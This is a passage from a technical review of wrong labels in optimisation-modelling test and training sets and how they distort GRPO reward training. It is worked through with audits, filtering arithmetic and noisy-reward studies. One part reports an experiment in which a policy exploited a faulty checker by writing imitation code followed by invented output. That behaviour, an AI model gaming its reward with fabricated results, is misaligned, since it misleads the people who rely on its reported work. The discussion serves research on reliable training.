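Test sets are small enough for people to check in full, and two teams have done so. Their results are worse than the figures for OR-Instruct, but they come from different data and can't be used to estimate how many training labels are wrong.

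Zhang and colleagues had operations research professors and doctoral students review three test sets four times over a month. They concluded that 50% of IndustryOR, 51% of MAMO ComplexLP and 41% of OptMATH needed correction or clarification. For Xiao and colleagues' survey, 11 experts looked for errors, and at least three confirmed each one. The survey reports error rates of at least 54.0% for IndustryOR, 26.4% for NL4OPT, 23.7% for ComplexLP and 8.1% for EasyLP.

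The two audits nearly agree on IndustryOR but differ by a factor of two on ComplexLP. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues also counted problems that were merely unclear about whether variables had to be whole numbers. The survey's figure may also be well below the true rate, since *OptiSkill* (2026), which follows the survey's cleaning work, leaves out 100 of the 211 ComplexLP problems (47%).

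Zhang and colleagues' breakdown shows that the faults differ from one test set to another (some problems have more than one):

| Fault | IndustryOR | MAMO ComplexLP | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 0 | 15 | 48 |
| Ambiguous text | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Unclear whether variables are whole numbers | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| Wrong solution | 25 | 42 | 10 |
| Infeasible | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 13 | 4 | 1 |
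| Problems affected | 50 | 106 | 68 |

Missing data is the main fault in OptMATH, where a language model wrote the problem descriptions from full tables. One problem gives the cost of assigning an aircraft to two routes and continues with "and so on". Nobody can work out the label from such a description, because it depends on the omitted numbers.

Ambiguity often concerns the objective. A facility-location problem in IndustryOR has two goals, minimal cost and maximal coverage, with no stated trade-off between them. Another problem in the set has no objective, and the OptiMind team added the goal of minimising pollution. This problem appears to be the delivery problem with trucks and electric vehicles that Chen and colleagues use as an example.

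The most obvious fault in the labels is a wrong solution. One OptMATH problem asks for the cheapest way to move medical supplies between eight cities. Its label was 6, but all the demand can be met at a cost of 4. City 6 can send its two spare units to City 3 at a cost of 1 each, and City 2 can send its one spare unit to City 0 at a cost of 2.

Infeasible problems can be hard to recognise. In one from IndustryOR, six students staff a computer lab for 14 hours a day, one at a time, and each may work at most two shifts a week. Given their availability, the lab needs at least three students on Monday, two on Tuesday, three on Wednesday, two on Thursday and three on Friday. That makes at least 13 shifts, but the students can work only 12. An infeasible problem can still have a label. Problem 46 in IndustryOR had a stored answer of 472.3 even though it had no feasible plan.

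Questions about whole numbers are the hardest to settle, and here even the experts' corrections are open to dispute. In another IndustryOR problem, a company earns £30 on each unit of product A and £10 on each unit of product B. It has 40 hours a week, and the products take 6 and 3 hours per unit. It must make at least three times as much B as A. The text adds that A takes four times as much storage space as B, and that the company can store at most four units of A. Zhang and colleagues changed the label from 146.667 to 160 and present this as a case of whole versus fractional quantities. Yet both values require fractional quantities. The difference comes from the storage rule, which may limit A alone (A ≤ 4) or the space that both products share (4A + B ≤ 16):

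| Reading of the storage rule | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on A alone | 160 | 150 |
| Shared space | 146.667 | 140 |

The old label fits the shared-space reading, which is arguably more natural because comparing the two products' storage needs would otherwise serve no purpose. A clarifying sentence could make any of the four values correct, and Zhang and colleagues add such sentences to unclear problems. Without one, a policy that returns 150 gets no reward even though its answer is reasonable.

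*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) avoids part of this problem in its evaluation by accepting an output if either its whole-number or its fractional optimum matches the label. But this rule also accepts a golf-course formulation that wrongly allows fractions of a cart.

Several teams have published corrected versions of the same test sets. *ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, re-annotated three existing sets and annotated a new one on logistics. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on four versions of IndustryOR, without hints and with a single attempt. It scored 69.7% on Chen and colleagues' version, 68.3% on Yang and colleagues', 66.7% on the survey's and 82.7% on OptiMind's own. These differences show that expert cleaning has not produced one agreed set of answers. They don't show which team has the best labels, because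 the survey's version contains fewer problems and OptiMind's may have clearer texts.

### Filtering out the easy problems

Developers often remove problems that a model can already solve, because it learns little from them. Chen and colleagues dropped a problem if a 32-billion-parameter model matched the label in eight out of ten attempts. They drew SIRL's training set at random from the about 70,000 problems that remained.

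This filter can raise the share of wrong labels. A capable model will often match a correct label, but it will rarely match a wrong one, so wrongly labelled problems look difficult and stay in. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 problems have wrong labels, and that the filter removes two-thirds of the correctly labelled problems but only a tenth of the others:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Share wrong |
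|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Removed | 600 | 10 | 2% |
| Remaining | 300 | 90 | 23% |

The filter removes some wrong labels, but their share more than doubles. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong at the start, and the filter removes a share c of the correctly labelled problems and w of the wrongly labelled ones, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

e′ = e(1 − w) / [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − c)].

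This is higher than e whenever c is greater than w. The gap between c and w depends on how the wrong labels arose. If labels are wrong because the text lacks data, few attempts will match them, and w will be close to zero. If a label is wrong because of a mistake that most models make, the filtering model may make the same mistake and match the label, and the filter will then remove the problem. In the example, the share of wrong labels would stay at 10% if the filter also removed two-thirds of the wrongly labelled problems.

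SIRL's filter is meant to retain hard problems, but the agreement check in OptMATH removes many of them because it keeps only problems on which a second model's answer matches the label. The labels that remain are more likely to be correct.

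## What does a wrong label teach the policy?

A label affects training only through the reward check, which compares it with the values that the policy's programs return. The harm a wrong label does therefore depends on whether those programs ever return it. If they never do, the problem is wasted. If the label is the result of a common mistake, the policy is rewarded for making that mistake, and every correct formulation counts as a failure.

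### One group of rollouts, four labels

The correct label for the bakery problem is 11. Suppose that the program behind the label left out the flour limit, so the stored value is 12. The policy samples eight rollouts. Five are correct and return 11, two forget the flour limit and return 12, and one forgets the oven limit and returns 19. If the reward depends only on the value match, GRPO gives these advantages:

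| Label | Five correct rollouts | Two without the flour limit | One without the oven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 12 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 19 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Any value that no rollout returns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers follow from the share p of rollouts that match the label. The rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so each matching rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer the match, the larger its advantage. This is useful on a hard problem with a correct label, where one success in eight should be strongly reinforced. But when the label is wrong, the rollouts that match it are mistakes, and each one is reinforced more strongly the rarer it is.

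The mistake is also self-reinforcing under the label 12. If training raises the number of rollouts that omit the flour limit from two to five, the arithmetic is the same as when OR-R1's majority vote settles on 12, and training makes the mistake more likely and the correct formulation less likely. Once all eight rollouts omit the limit, every advantage is zero, so training on this problem stops changing the policy, which no longer samples the correct formulation.

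Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general account of GRPO with faulty rewards. They use a quantity from medical testing, Youden's J:

J = (share of correct outputs that earn reward) − (share of wrong outputs that earn reward).

In their model, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong outputs by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Rad and colleagues use J to describe a checker, but the calculation also applies to a single problem. J is 1 with the label 11 and 0 with a label that no rollout reaches. With the label 12, none of the correct rollouts and two of the three wrong ones earn reward, so J is −0.67. Dividing by σ, which is 0.43, gives −1.54, the gap in the table between the correct rollouts, at −0.58, and the average of the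 three wrong ones, at +0.96.

### Which wrong labels can a policy reach?

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the policy can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. A language model gives almost any output some tiny probability, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the wrong value appears among the sampled rollouts. If the policy returns that value 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing it. If the policy returns it 25% of the time, as with the flour mistake above, the chance is 90%.

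How likely the policy is to return a wrong label's value depends on how the label went wrong. The policy has little chance of returning the stored value when an OptMATH description leaves out most of a cost table, or when the value is an arbitrary number stored with an infeasible problem. But if the label came from a language model's modelling mistake, another language model may well make the same mistake. Majority voting can fail to filter out such shared mistakes.

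SIRL's filter for easy problems removes only the most common of these mistakes. If the filtering model makes the same mistake in, say, a quarter or half of its attempts, the wrong label stays in the data, and the policy can still easily produce an answer that matches it.

### When training compares rewards across problems

The last row of the table contains zeros because the reward in the example consists only of the value match, and because GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts for the same problem. Neither is true of SIRL.

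SIRL also rewards format and execution, so eight well-formatted programs that run but miss the label earn 1.5 points each. Chen and colleagues then normalise rewards across a mini-batch that contains other problems. Suppose the mini-batch holds one other problem, on which all eight rollouts match the label and earn 3.5. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so each bakery rollout gets an advantage of −1, ignoring the KL penalty. The update makes the five correct formulations less likely, even though none of the incorrect ones earned a higher reward.

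Much of this pressure should cancel out over many updates. An equal penalty on every possible output favours none of them, and a formulation becomes less likely in a given update mainly because it was sampled more often than its probability would predict. The effect is closer to extra noise than to a steady push towards a particular error. Only the execution term pushes the policy steadily in one direction, towards code that runs.

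### Random errors

Several experiments on mathematics and code have found that reinforcement learning works well despite faulty rewards. Most of these experiments add errors at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. With a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for a group of rollouts, so that failing programs earned what passing ones should have earned, and vice versa.

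With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average test score on 90 held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with faultless rewards. The score fell by about 2 points at 30% and substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are rough; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The advantage formula explains most of this tolerance. Reversing a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage of a rollout is

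(1 − p)·A − p·A = (1 − 2p)·A,

where A is its advantage under correct rewards. At 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points the right way. Reversing single rollouts does more damage, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, the best score during training was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% under faultless rewards, although only two noisy runs support that figure.

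This tolerance does not carry over to wrong labels. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments do not model a checker with persistent blind spots. If a problem comes up five times in training and each reward has a 20% chance of being reversed, the reversed rewards outnumber the correct ones with a probability of only 6%, whereas a wrong stored label is wrong all five times.

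Other studies of random errors reach similar results, with exceptions. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. Their theory also implies that errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as J is positive. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw roughly that pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where they trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They randomly rewarded wrong answers or withheld reward from correct ones, at rates of 20% and 50%, and this mostly delayed learning.

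*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, versus 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions.

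The survey adds, however, that random errors can lower the final accuracy as well as delay reaching it when training has a limited number of steps or a KL penalty, and SIRL has both.

A policy that improves under bad rewards hasn't necessarily learned from them. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct ones raised it by 29.1. The gains mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the training data contained the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest more than half the time. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this concern affects much of the field.

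### Labels that the policy can reach

Yang and colleagues tested reachable and unreachable labels directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the labels. In one version, the replacement was a string that the model was unlikely to produce. In the other, it was a wrong answer that the model had just given. Average accuracy on six mathematics test sets, which was 24.8% before training, came out as follows:

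| Share of wrong labels | Unreachable | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The last row fits the arithmetic for the bakery. When 90% of the labels were wrong and unreachable, the remaining 80 problems were enough to raise accuracy by more than 11 points, but when the wrong labels were reachable, the model ended up worse than it started. In the middle of the table, accuracy differs by less than 2 points between the two kinds of error, so the effect of reachability varied with the error rate. The difference was clearer on three tests of scientific and general knowledge, where the model trained with half the labels wrong averaged 57.2% if those labels were unreachable and 49.1% if they were reachable.

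Unlike these reachable labels, a stored label never changes. Yang and colleagues kept picking new wrong labels from the model's current output, so the model could always produce them. Their setup may overstate the harm of a fixed label, since in some groups no rollout will match it. But changing the label may also keep any one mistake from building up the way the flour mistake does.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took fixed labels from a set of supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. Earlier work had trained the same model on this set and reported surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang checked the answers with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the answers were actually correct. This left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

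Training on wrong labels with GRPO lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on competition problems, compared with training on correct labels. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the test sets, the drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

The training reward did not reveal the problem. On average it was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. The model's answers also became less varied, and its solve rate over several attempts at each problem fell by up to 6.1 points from its level before training. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The same thing happens on a small scale in the bakery example, where the share of rollouts without the flour limit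 rises from two in eight to all of them.

When the labels were random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This seems to conflict with the idea that unreachable labels are harmless, but the model can match a random whole number by luck, unlike a meaningless string. With the paper's group size of 16, a single lucky match gets an advantage of about +3.9, which strongly reinforces whatever reasoning led to it. This could explain the damage, though the paper does not test this.

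### Mistakes that many models share

Labels in optimisation modelling usually come from a model other than the one being trained, so Zhu and Kang's result applies only if the two models make the same mistakes. Some evidence suggests that they do. Zhang and colleagues wrote their hints about common errors after studying GPT-OSS-20B. The same hints also improved Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on all three of the study's test sets and raised GPT-5's accuracy on MAMO ComplexLP by up to 4.7 points. If the models had unrelated weaknesses, hints written for one would be unlikely to help the others this much.

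Shared mistakes also make a wrong label lead to wrong rewards more often. Gupta and Joshi report that in the TTRL experiments, which use the policy's majority answer as the label, only 37% of labels but 92% of rewards were correct at the start of training. Most rollouts were wrong, but their answers varied, so they rarely matched the wrong label. In the bakery example, the policy gets five of eight rollouts right and two of its three errors are the same answer, 12, so a label of 12 gives the wrong reward to seven of the eight.

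A mistake can recur across problems as well as across models. Zhang and colleagues, for example, repeatedly found errors such as leaving out capacity limits. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest what happens if training keeps rewarding one such habit. They altered the checker to accept any answer containing a chosen word, even if the arithmetic was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it but otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker.

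The difference depends on two things: how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start, and whether it goes together with right or wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measure the second with

C(t) = the average advantage, under correct rewards, of the outputs that show behaviour t.

Common behaviours led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare behaviours with a negative C died out. In the bakery group, omitting the flour limit has a C of −1.29 and a frequency of 25%, so it is one of the common, harmful behaviours.

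The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The altered checker rewarded the chosen word on every problem, whereas wrong labels affect only some problems, and the correct labels on the rest counteract the habit. But the altered checker also kept rewarding correct answers, which earn no reward when the label is wrong.

That second difference may matter a great deal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined weak Python tests that passed some wrong programs as well as the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. Correct programs were still rewarded, so training did not discourage the policy from writing them. Under a bakery label of 12, a correct program loses reward.

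### Can correct labels elsewhere make up for it?

The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to include a capacity limit on one problem can help on another. Yang and colleagues observed this effect with half the labels wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of the policy's most common answer rose at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind.

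Their theory puts the highest tolerable share of wrong labels at

ρ = γC / (γC + W).

Here C and W are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how strongly learning on the correctly labelled ones carries over. If C and W are equal, the policy can tolerate up to half its labels being wrong when the carry-over is complete (γ = 1), and up to a third when γ is 0.5. The theory assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. This assumption fails when the wrong label matches a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

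Carry-over between problems could also do harm. If the labels on several transport and production problems all come from programs that omit capacity limits, they all reward the same omission, and the policy may carry it from one problem to the others. Random errors don't share a pattern that the policy could carry over in this way.

Yang and colleagues use the early improvement to repair labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the policy's majority answer if that answer has consistently been the majority and its share is growing. With half the labels wrong but reachable, this raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests from 35.5% to 41.9%. In the original bakery group, the method could replace 12 with 11, because five of the eight rollouts are correct. If most rollouts omitted the flour limit, the majority answer would also be 12 and the label would stay wrong.

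Methods that correct for a known error rate have a similar weakness, because they assume that errors occur independently of the question. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rate and still saw no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors in a task that resembles optimisation modelling. The policy turns a question into a database query and earns reward if the query returns the same result as a stored query. In a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, they found and corrected errors in 372. They trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on each version of the sample. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples. People made these errors, so the result is weak evidence about mistakes that language models share.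 It does show that uncorrected errors in ordinary training data can substantially reduce accuracy, even for large models.

### The evidence from optimisation modelling

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained GPT-OSS-20B on several versions of OptiMind's data. They report a weighted average of first-attempt accuracy, without hints, on their three cleaned test sets:

| Training data | Accuracy |
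|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.2% |
| Original data | 57.9% |
| Full cleaning recipe | 81.7% |

Training on the original data was worse than no training, but wrong labels are only one possible reason. The full recipe also fills in missing numbers, resolves ambiguities, generates new OptMATH problems and replaces the worked solutions with ones from GPT-OSS-120B. Any of these could account for part of the 23.8-point difference. The original solutions may also have been poor examples for a model that already reasoned well.

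Another version comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. The team kept the original problems and stored answers, had GPT-OSS-120B write 64 solutions to each problem, and trained on one that matched the stored answer. When the stored answer was wrong, this amounted to searching for a mistake that reproduced it. The resulting model scored below the full recipe, as did all the alternatives. But this version also kept the gaps and ambiguities in the original texts, so it does not measure the effect of the labels alone.

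All of these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a faulty solution even if it would never have made that mistake itself. In reinforcement learning, wrong labels can reward only the mistakes that the policy itself makes, but they can make those mistakes more common with every update. The 57.9% could therefore overstate or understate the harm that the same labels would do as rewards.

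Zhang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the original data with a different model, Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from roughly 25% to 49% after supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, while GPT-OSS-20B reached about 70% on the cleaned tests. They point out that the two base models differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone. The improvement also doesn't show that the flawed labels were good enough, since some of it may come from learning to write programs that run.

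A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice by reinforcement learning on the same problems, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. It could use the OR-Instruct problems whose stored answer changed in Zhang and colleagues' relabelling even though no missing data had to be filled in. Experts would first have to decide which answer is right for each problem.

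## When does a wrong formulation return the right value?

Even if every label were correct, some wrong formulations would still earn reward, such as a bakery formulation that omits the limit on bread demand. A wrong formulation can return the right value by coincidence in several ways, most of which depend on how the mistake changes the set of feasible plans.

### Missing constraints

Let F be the feasible set of a correct formulation that maximises profit, and let v be the best profit in F. Removing a constraint gives a set G that contains all of F and perhaps more, so the best profit in G is at least v. The solver therefore still returns v exactly when no plan in G earns more than v.

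In the bakery example, dropping the bread limit doesn't enlarge the set of feasible plans. If customers would buy only two trays of bread, dropping the limit would allow new plans, such as four trays of bread and no cakes. That plan earns 8, and none of the other new plans earns more than 11.

A new plan can also tie with the old optimum. If cakes and bread both earned 3 a tray, the best profit under the two-tray limit on bread would be 12. Without the limit, four trays of bread would also earn 12, and the solver could return that plan. The value would match even though the plan calls for twice as much bread as customers will buy.

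A short calculation shows which constraints the value depends on. Add twice the oven constraint to the flour constraint:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is the profit, so these two constraints alone prove that no plan earns more than 11. Any formulation that has the right objective, keeps both constraints and still allows the plan (3, 1) must return 11, whatever other errors it contains. Every linear program with an optimum has a proof of this kind that uses no more constraints than there are variables (counting limits such as x ≥ 0 as constraints). If a linear program has two variables and six stated constraints, a formulation could therefore drop at least four of them at once without changing the value. This guarantee does not hold when variables must be whole numbers, but the rule about the enlarged set still does.

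*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from NLP4LP, another collection of word problems. A language model was asked to minimise the number of boxes and left out the requirement to use at least five large ones. The best plan without that requirement still uses six large boxes, along with 20 small ones, so the answer is 26 either way.

A formulation can omit a central rule and still return the right value. In vehicle routing, vehicles leave a depot, visit customers and return, so a formulation needs a rule against closed loops of customers that never touch the depot. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) shows an instance in which leaving out this rule doesn't change the lowest cost. On another instance, the same formulation could send a vehicle around a loop it cannot reach.

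### Extra constraints

An added constraint shrinks the feasible set, and the optimal value stays the same exactly when at least one optimal plan remains feasible. Suppose a rollout adds x ≥ y to the bakery problem, perhaps on the assumption that cakes must make up at least half of the output. The plan (3, 1) satisfies this constraint, so the solver still returns 11. With ten oven hours, however, the correct formulation would give three trays of cakes and five of bread, for a profit of 19, while the faulty one would allow only three trays of bread and return 15.

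*ORGEval* (2025) has a similar example about car production. With a production capacity of 80 and a demand limit of 40, the correct formulation and one with a mistaken extra constraint both give a solution of 40 SUVs, for a revenue of $2,000.

A formulation can also return the right value when it makes an existing constraint too strict. In an IndustryOR problem that Wu and colleagues reviewed, anyone who buys chairs from supplier A must also buy at least 10 chairs from supplier B. The language model's formulation required at least 10 orders from B, or 100 chairs. The cheapest plan buys only from supplier C and costs 4,000 under either constraint.

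Reversing an inequality removes the original constraint and adds its opposite. The optimal value stays the same only if removing the original allows no better solution and the opposite constraint keeps at least one original optimum feasible. These conditions are hard to meet together, and none of the bakery's three limits meets both. Reversing the oven limit gives 19, reversing the flour limit gives 12, and reversing the bread limit leaves no feasible plan.

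### Wrong variable types

Allowing fractions enlarges the feasible set and requiring whole numbers shrinks it, so the same two rules apply. The choice makes no difference to the original bakery problem, but if the flour ran out after two and a half trays of cakes, the fractional optimum would be 10.5 and the whole-number optimum 10.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, give a rough idea of how often a formulation can omit a whole-number requirement and still return the right value. They solved the official NL4OPT formulations with fractional variables and again with whole-number ones. At least one version reproduced the published label in 189 problems. Of these, 71 matched only with whole numbers. In the other 118, the fractional version matched, so a value check would not detect the omission.

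### Errors in the data or the objective

A formulation with a wrong number still returns the right value if the optimal value doesn't depend on that number. Another IndustryOR problem in Wu and colleagues' review is to find the network path with the greatest bandwidth. The formulation gave each link the same bandwidth in both directions, which was wrong for several links. The best path, from A through C and D to E, uses none of the wrong numbers, so the formulation still returned the correct bandwidth of 84.

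An error in a term that equals zero at the optimum can also leave the objective value unchanged. In an inventory problem, a model reversed the signs for shortage and surplus, so unmet demand incurred no penalty. The instance has a plan with no penalties, so the correct value is zero, and the faulty formulation also returns zero. Li and colleagues mention the simpler case of a formulation that omits such a term.

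Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a rollout for the bakery swaps the profits, so that cakes earn 2 and bread earns 3. The solver returns 12, from four trays of bread. If the rollout swaps only the limits, allowing five trays of cakes and three of bread, the solver again returns 12, from four trays of cakes. With both mistakes, it returns the correct value, 11, but recommends one tray of cakes and three of bread, which would actually earn 9. The value stays right whatever the profits and limits are, because the formulation is the correct one with the product names exchanged.

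For some problems, the objective value carries almost no information about the formulation. If a timetable only has to be feasible, the objective is a constant such as zero, and every formulation with at least one feasible plan returns it. If a problem is infeasible and the label records that status, as Guan and colleagues' labels can, every infeasible formulation matches the label. *ORGEval* describes a faulty formulation that requires at least 19 hours of labour when only 10 are available. This mistake makes it infeasible, so it matches a correct formulation that is infeasible for a different reason.

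### How often single errors go unnoticed

Li and Hai measured this with deliberately damaged formulations, which software testers call mutants. They started from 326 correct formulations of NL4OPT problems and introduced one error at a time, making up to three mutants of each kind per problem. For the eight kinds that represent ordinary modelling errors, 1,321 of 5,545 mutants (23.8%) still returned the correct value:

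| Error | Mutants | Value unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint omitted | 846 | 42% |
| Coefficient replaced by a fixed constant | 755 | 36% |
| Coefficients of two activities swapped in a constraint | 720 | 33% |
| Limit replaced by a fixed constant | 709 | 34% |
| Term omitted from the objective | 647 | 15% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 693 | 12% |
| Inequality reversed | 849 | 5% |
| Maximising and minimising confused | 326 | 1% |

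The pattern fits the rules above, because an omitted constraint has to meet only one condition to go unnoticed, while a reversed one has to meet two. Li and Hai also tested an error outside these eight kinds, multiplying a single number by ten, and the objective value stayed the same in 30% of 750 cases.

The 23.8% is a rate over artificial errors, and it would change with the mix of errors. Li and Hai made about as many reversed inequalities as omissions, whereas a language model makes each mistake at its own rate and often makes several at once. Nor does the figure say what share of a model's matches are wrong, because that also depends on how often the model is right. If a share c of its formulations is correct and all of those match, and a share q of the wrong ones match too, the wrong share of the matches is

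(1 − c)q / [c + (1 − c)q].

With q at 23.8%, this comes to 3% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 14% for one that is right 60% of the time.

### What reviewers found in real outputs

Li and Hai also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, write eight candidate formulations for each of 239 NL4OPT problems. Of the 1,474 valid candidates, 562 matched the labelled optimal value. An automatic check then changed the numbers in each problem and flagged 155 of these 562 because their optimal values did not respond as they should.

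A language model then compared all 155 candidates with the problem texts. People reviewed every case it labelled a true violation or uncertain, and a random sample of the rest. Five candidates had the fault the check had reported, 31 had some other fault, and 119 were correct. One faulty candidate treated a capacity as a minimum, and the optimum happened to use exactly that amount. Others contained invented constraints.

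In total, 36 of the 562 matches (6.4%) were wrong formulations. The true share is probably higher, because nobody read the 407 matches that the check passed. In the form used here, the check also can't detect omitted constraints, the error that most often leaves the value unchanged. It caught none of the 846 omission mutants.

The 6.4% figure could be too high for two reasons. The 31 include formulations with vacuous constraints, which are clumsy but harmless because they exclude nothing. Some candidates may also have matched a wrong label, which would not be a coincidence in the sense used here. In 18 of 207 problems, neither the fractional nor the whole-number optimum of the official formulation equals the published label. The 6.4% is therefore a minimum only under a strict definition of a correct formulation, and only if the labels involved are right.

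In contrast, all 30 OptiMind-RL outputs sampled in the audit by Zhang and colleagues were correct. If a share p of all matches were wrong, the probability that a random sample of 30 contained none of them would be (1 − p)³⁰. This is 14% when p is 6.4%, the rate Li and Hai found, and 4% when p is 10%. The audit therefore makes an error rate above about 10% unlikely, but a rate as high as Li and Hai's would not be surprising.

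The two studies also examined very different outputs. OptiMind-RL has 20 billion parameters and was trained for this task, and its first attempts matched 72% to 85% of the labels, depending on the test set. Only 38% of Qwen's valid candidates matched. A model that is right more often produces fewer wrong formulations that could match by chance, and the OptiMind team had corrected its labels first. But OptiMind's test problems are harder than those in NL4OPT and tend to have more constraints, which creates more opportunities for an omission to go unnoticed.

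Three other studies help narrow the range. Wu and colleagues read all 359 matching outputs that DeepSeek V4 Flash produced on six collections of problems. In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), experts read the mathematical formulations written by a base model and by an improved system that draws on stored experience. The problems were in robust optimisation, which looks for plans that remain feasible over a range of possible data. Luo and colleagues had two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, write programs for routing problems, then tested automatically whether each program accepted a valid set of routes and rejected invalid ones.

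| Study | Source of the outputs | Matches | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai | Qwen2.5-7B, NL4OPT | 562 | 36 (6.4%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | OptiMind-RL, three cleaned test sets | 30 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, six collections | 359 | 4 (1.1%) |
| *Automated Reformulation* | Base model, robust optimisation | 58 | 3 (5.2%) |
| *Automated Reformulation* | Improved system, robust optimisation | 62 | 0 |
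| Luo and colleagues | Two leading models, vehicle routing | 7,347 | 550 (7.5%) |

Wu and colleagues' result is the best evidence that the mutant rate doesn't carry over to real outputs. DeepSeek V4 Flash returned a wrong value 442 times. If its wrong formulations had returned the right value as often as the mutants did, those 442 would be 76.2% of the total, and about 138 more would be among the outputs that matched the reference value. The reviewers found only four there. This is probably because a real wrong formulation tends to contain several errors, or larger ones, and it takes only one error that affects the optimum to make the value wrong.

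The high rate for routing suggests that the type of problem matters as much as the strength of the model. Of the 550 failures, 450 were missing constraints and 100 were extra ones. More than half of the missing constraints (268) were the most basic rules, that every customer must be served and every route must connect to the depot. Routing problems combine many such rules, and these instances had at most 12 customers, so the optimal plan may often have satisfied a missing rule anyway.

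Reviewers also differ in what they count as an error. Wu and colleagues looked for substantive inconsistencies with the problem text, and their system accepts redundant but valid constraints, whereas Li and Hai counted vacuous constraints as defects. Different standards may also help explain why none of these rates is close to the 31.1% that Li and colleagues report for some models.

### Hard problems are riskier

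These rates are averages over matches, and most matches come from problems that are easy for the model. Training puts more weight on matches from harder problems, because pipelines such as SIRL filter out easy problems and GRPO reinforces rare matches most strongly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of wrong formulations match the label, whatever the difficulty of the problem. The formula above then gives:

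| Share of rollouts that are correct | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
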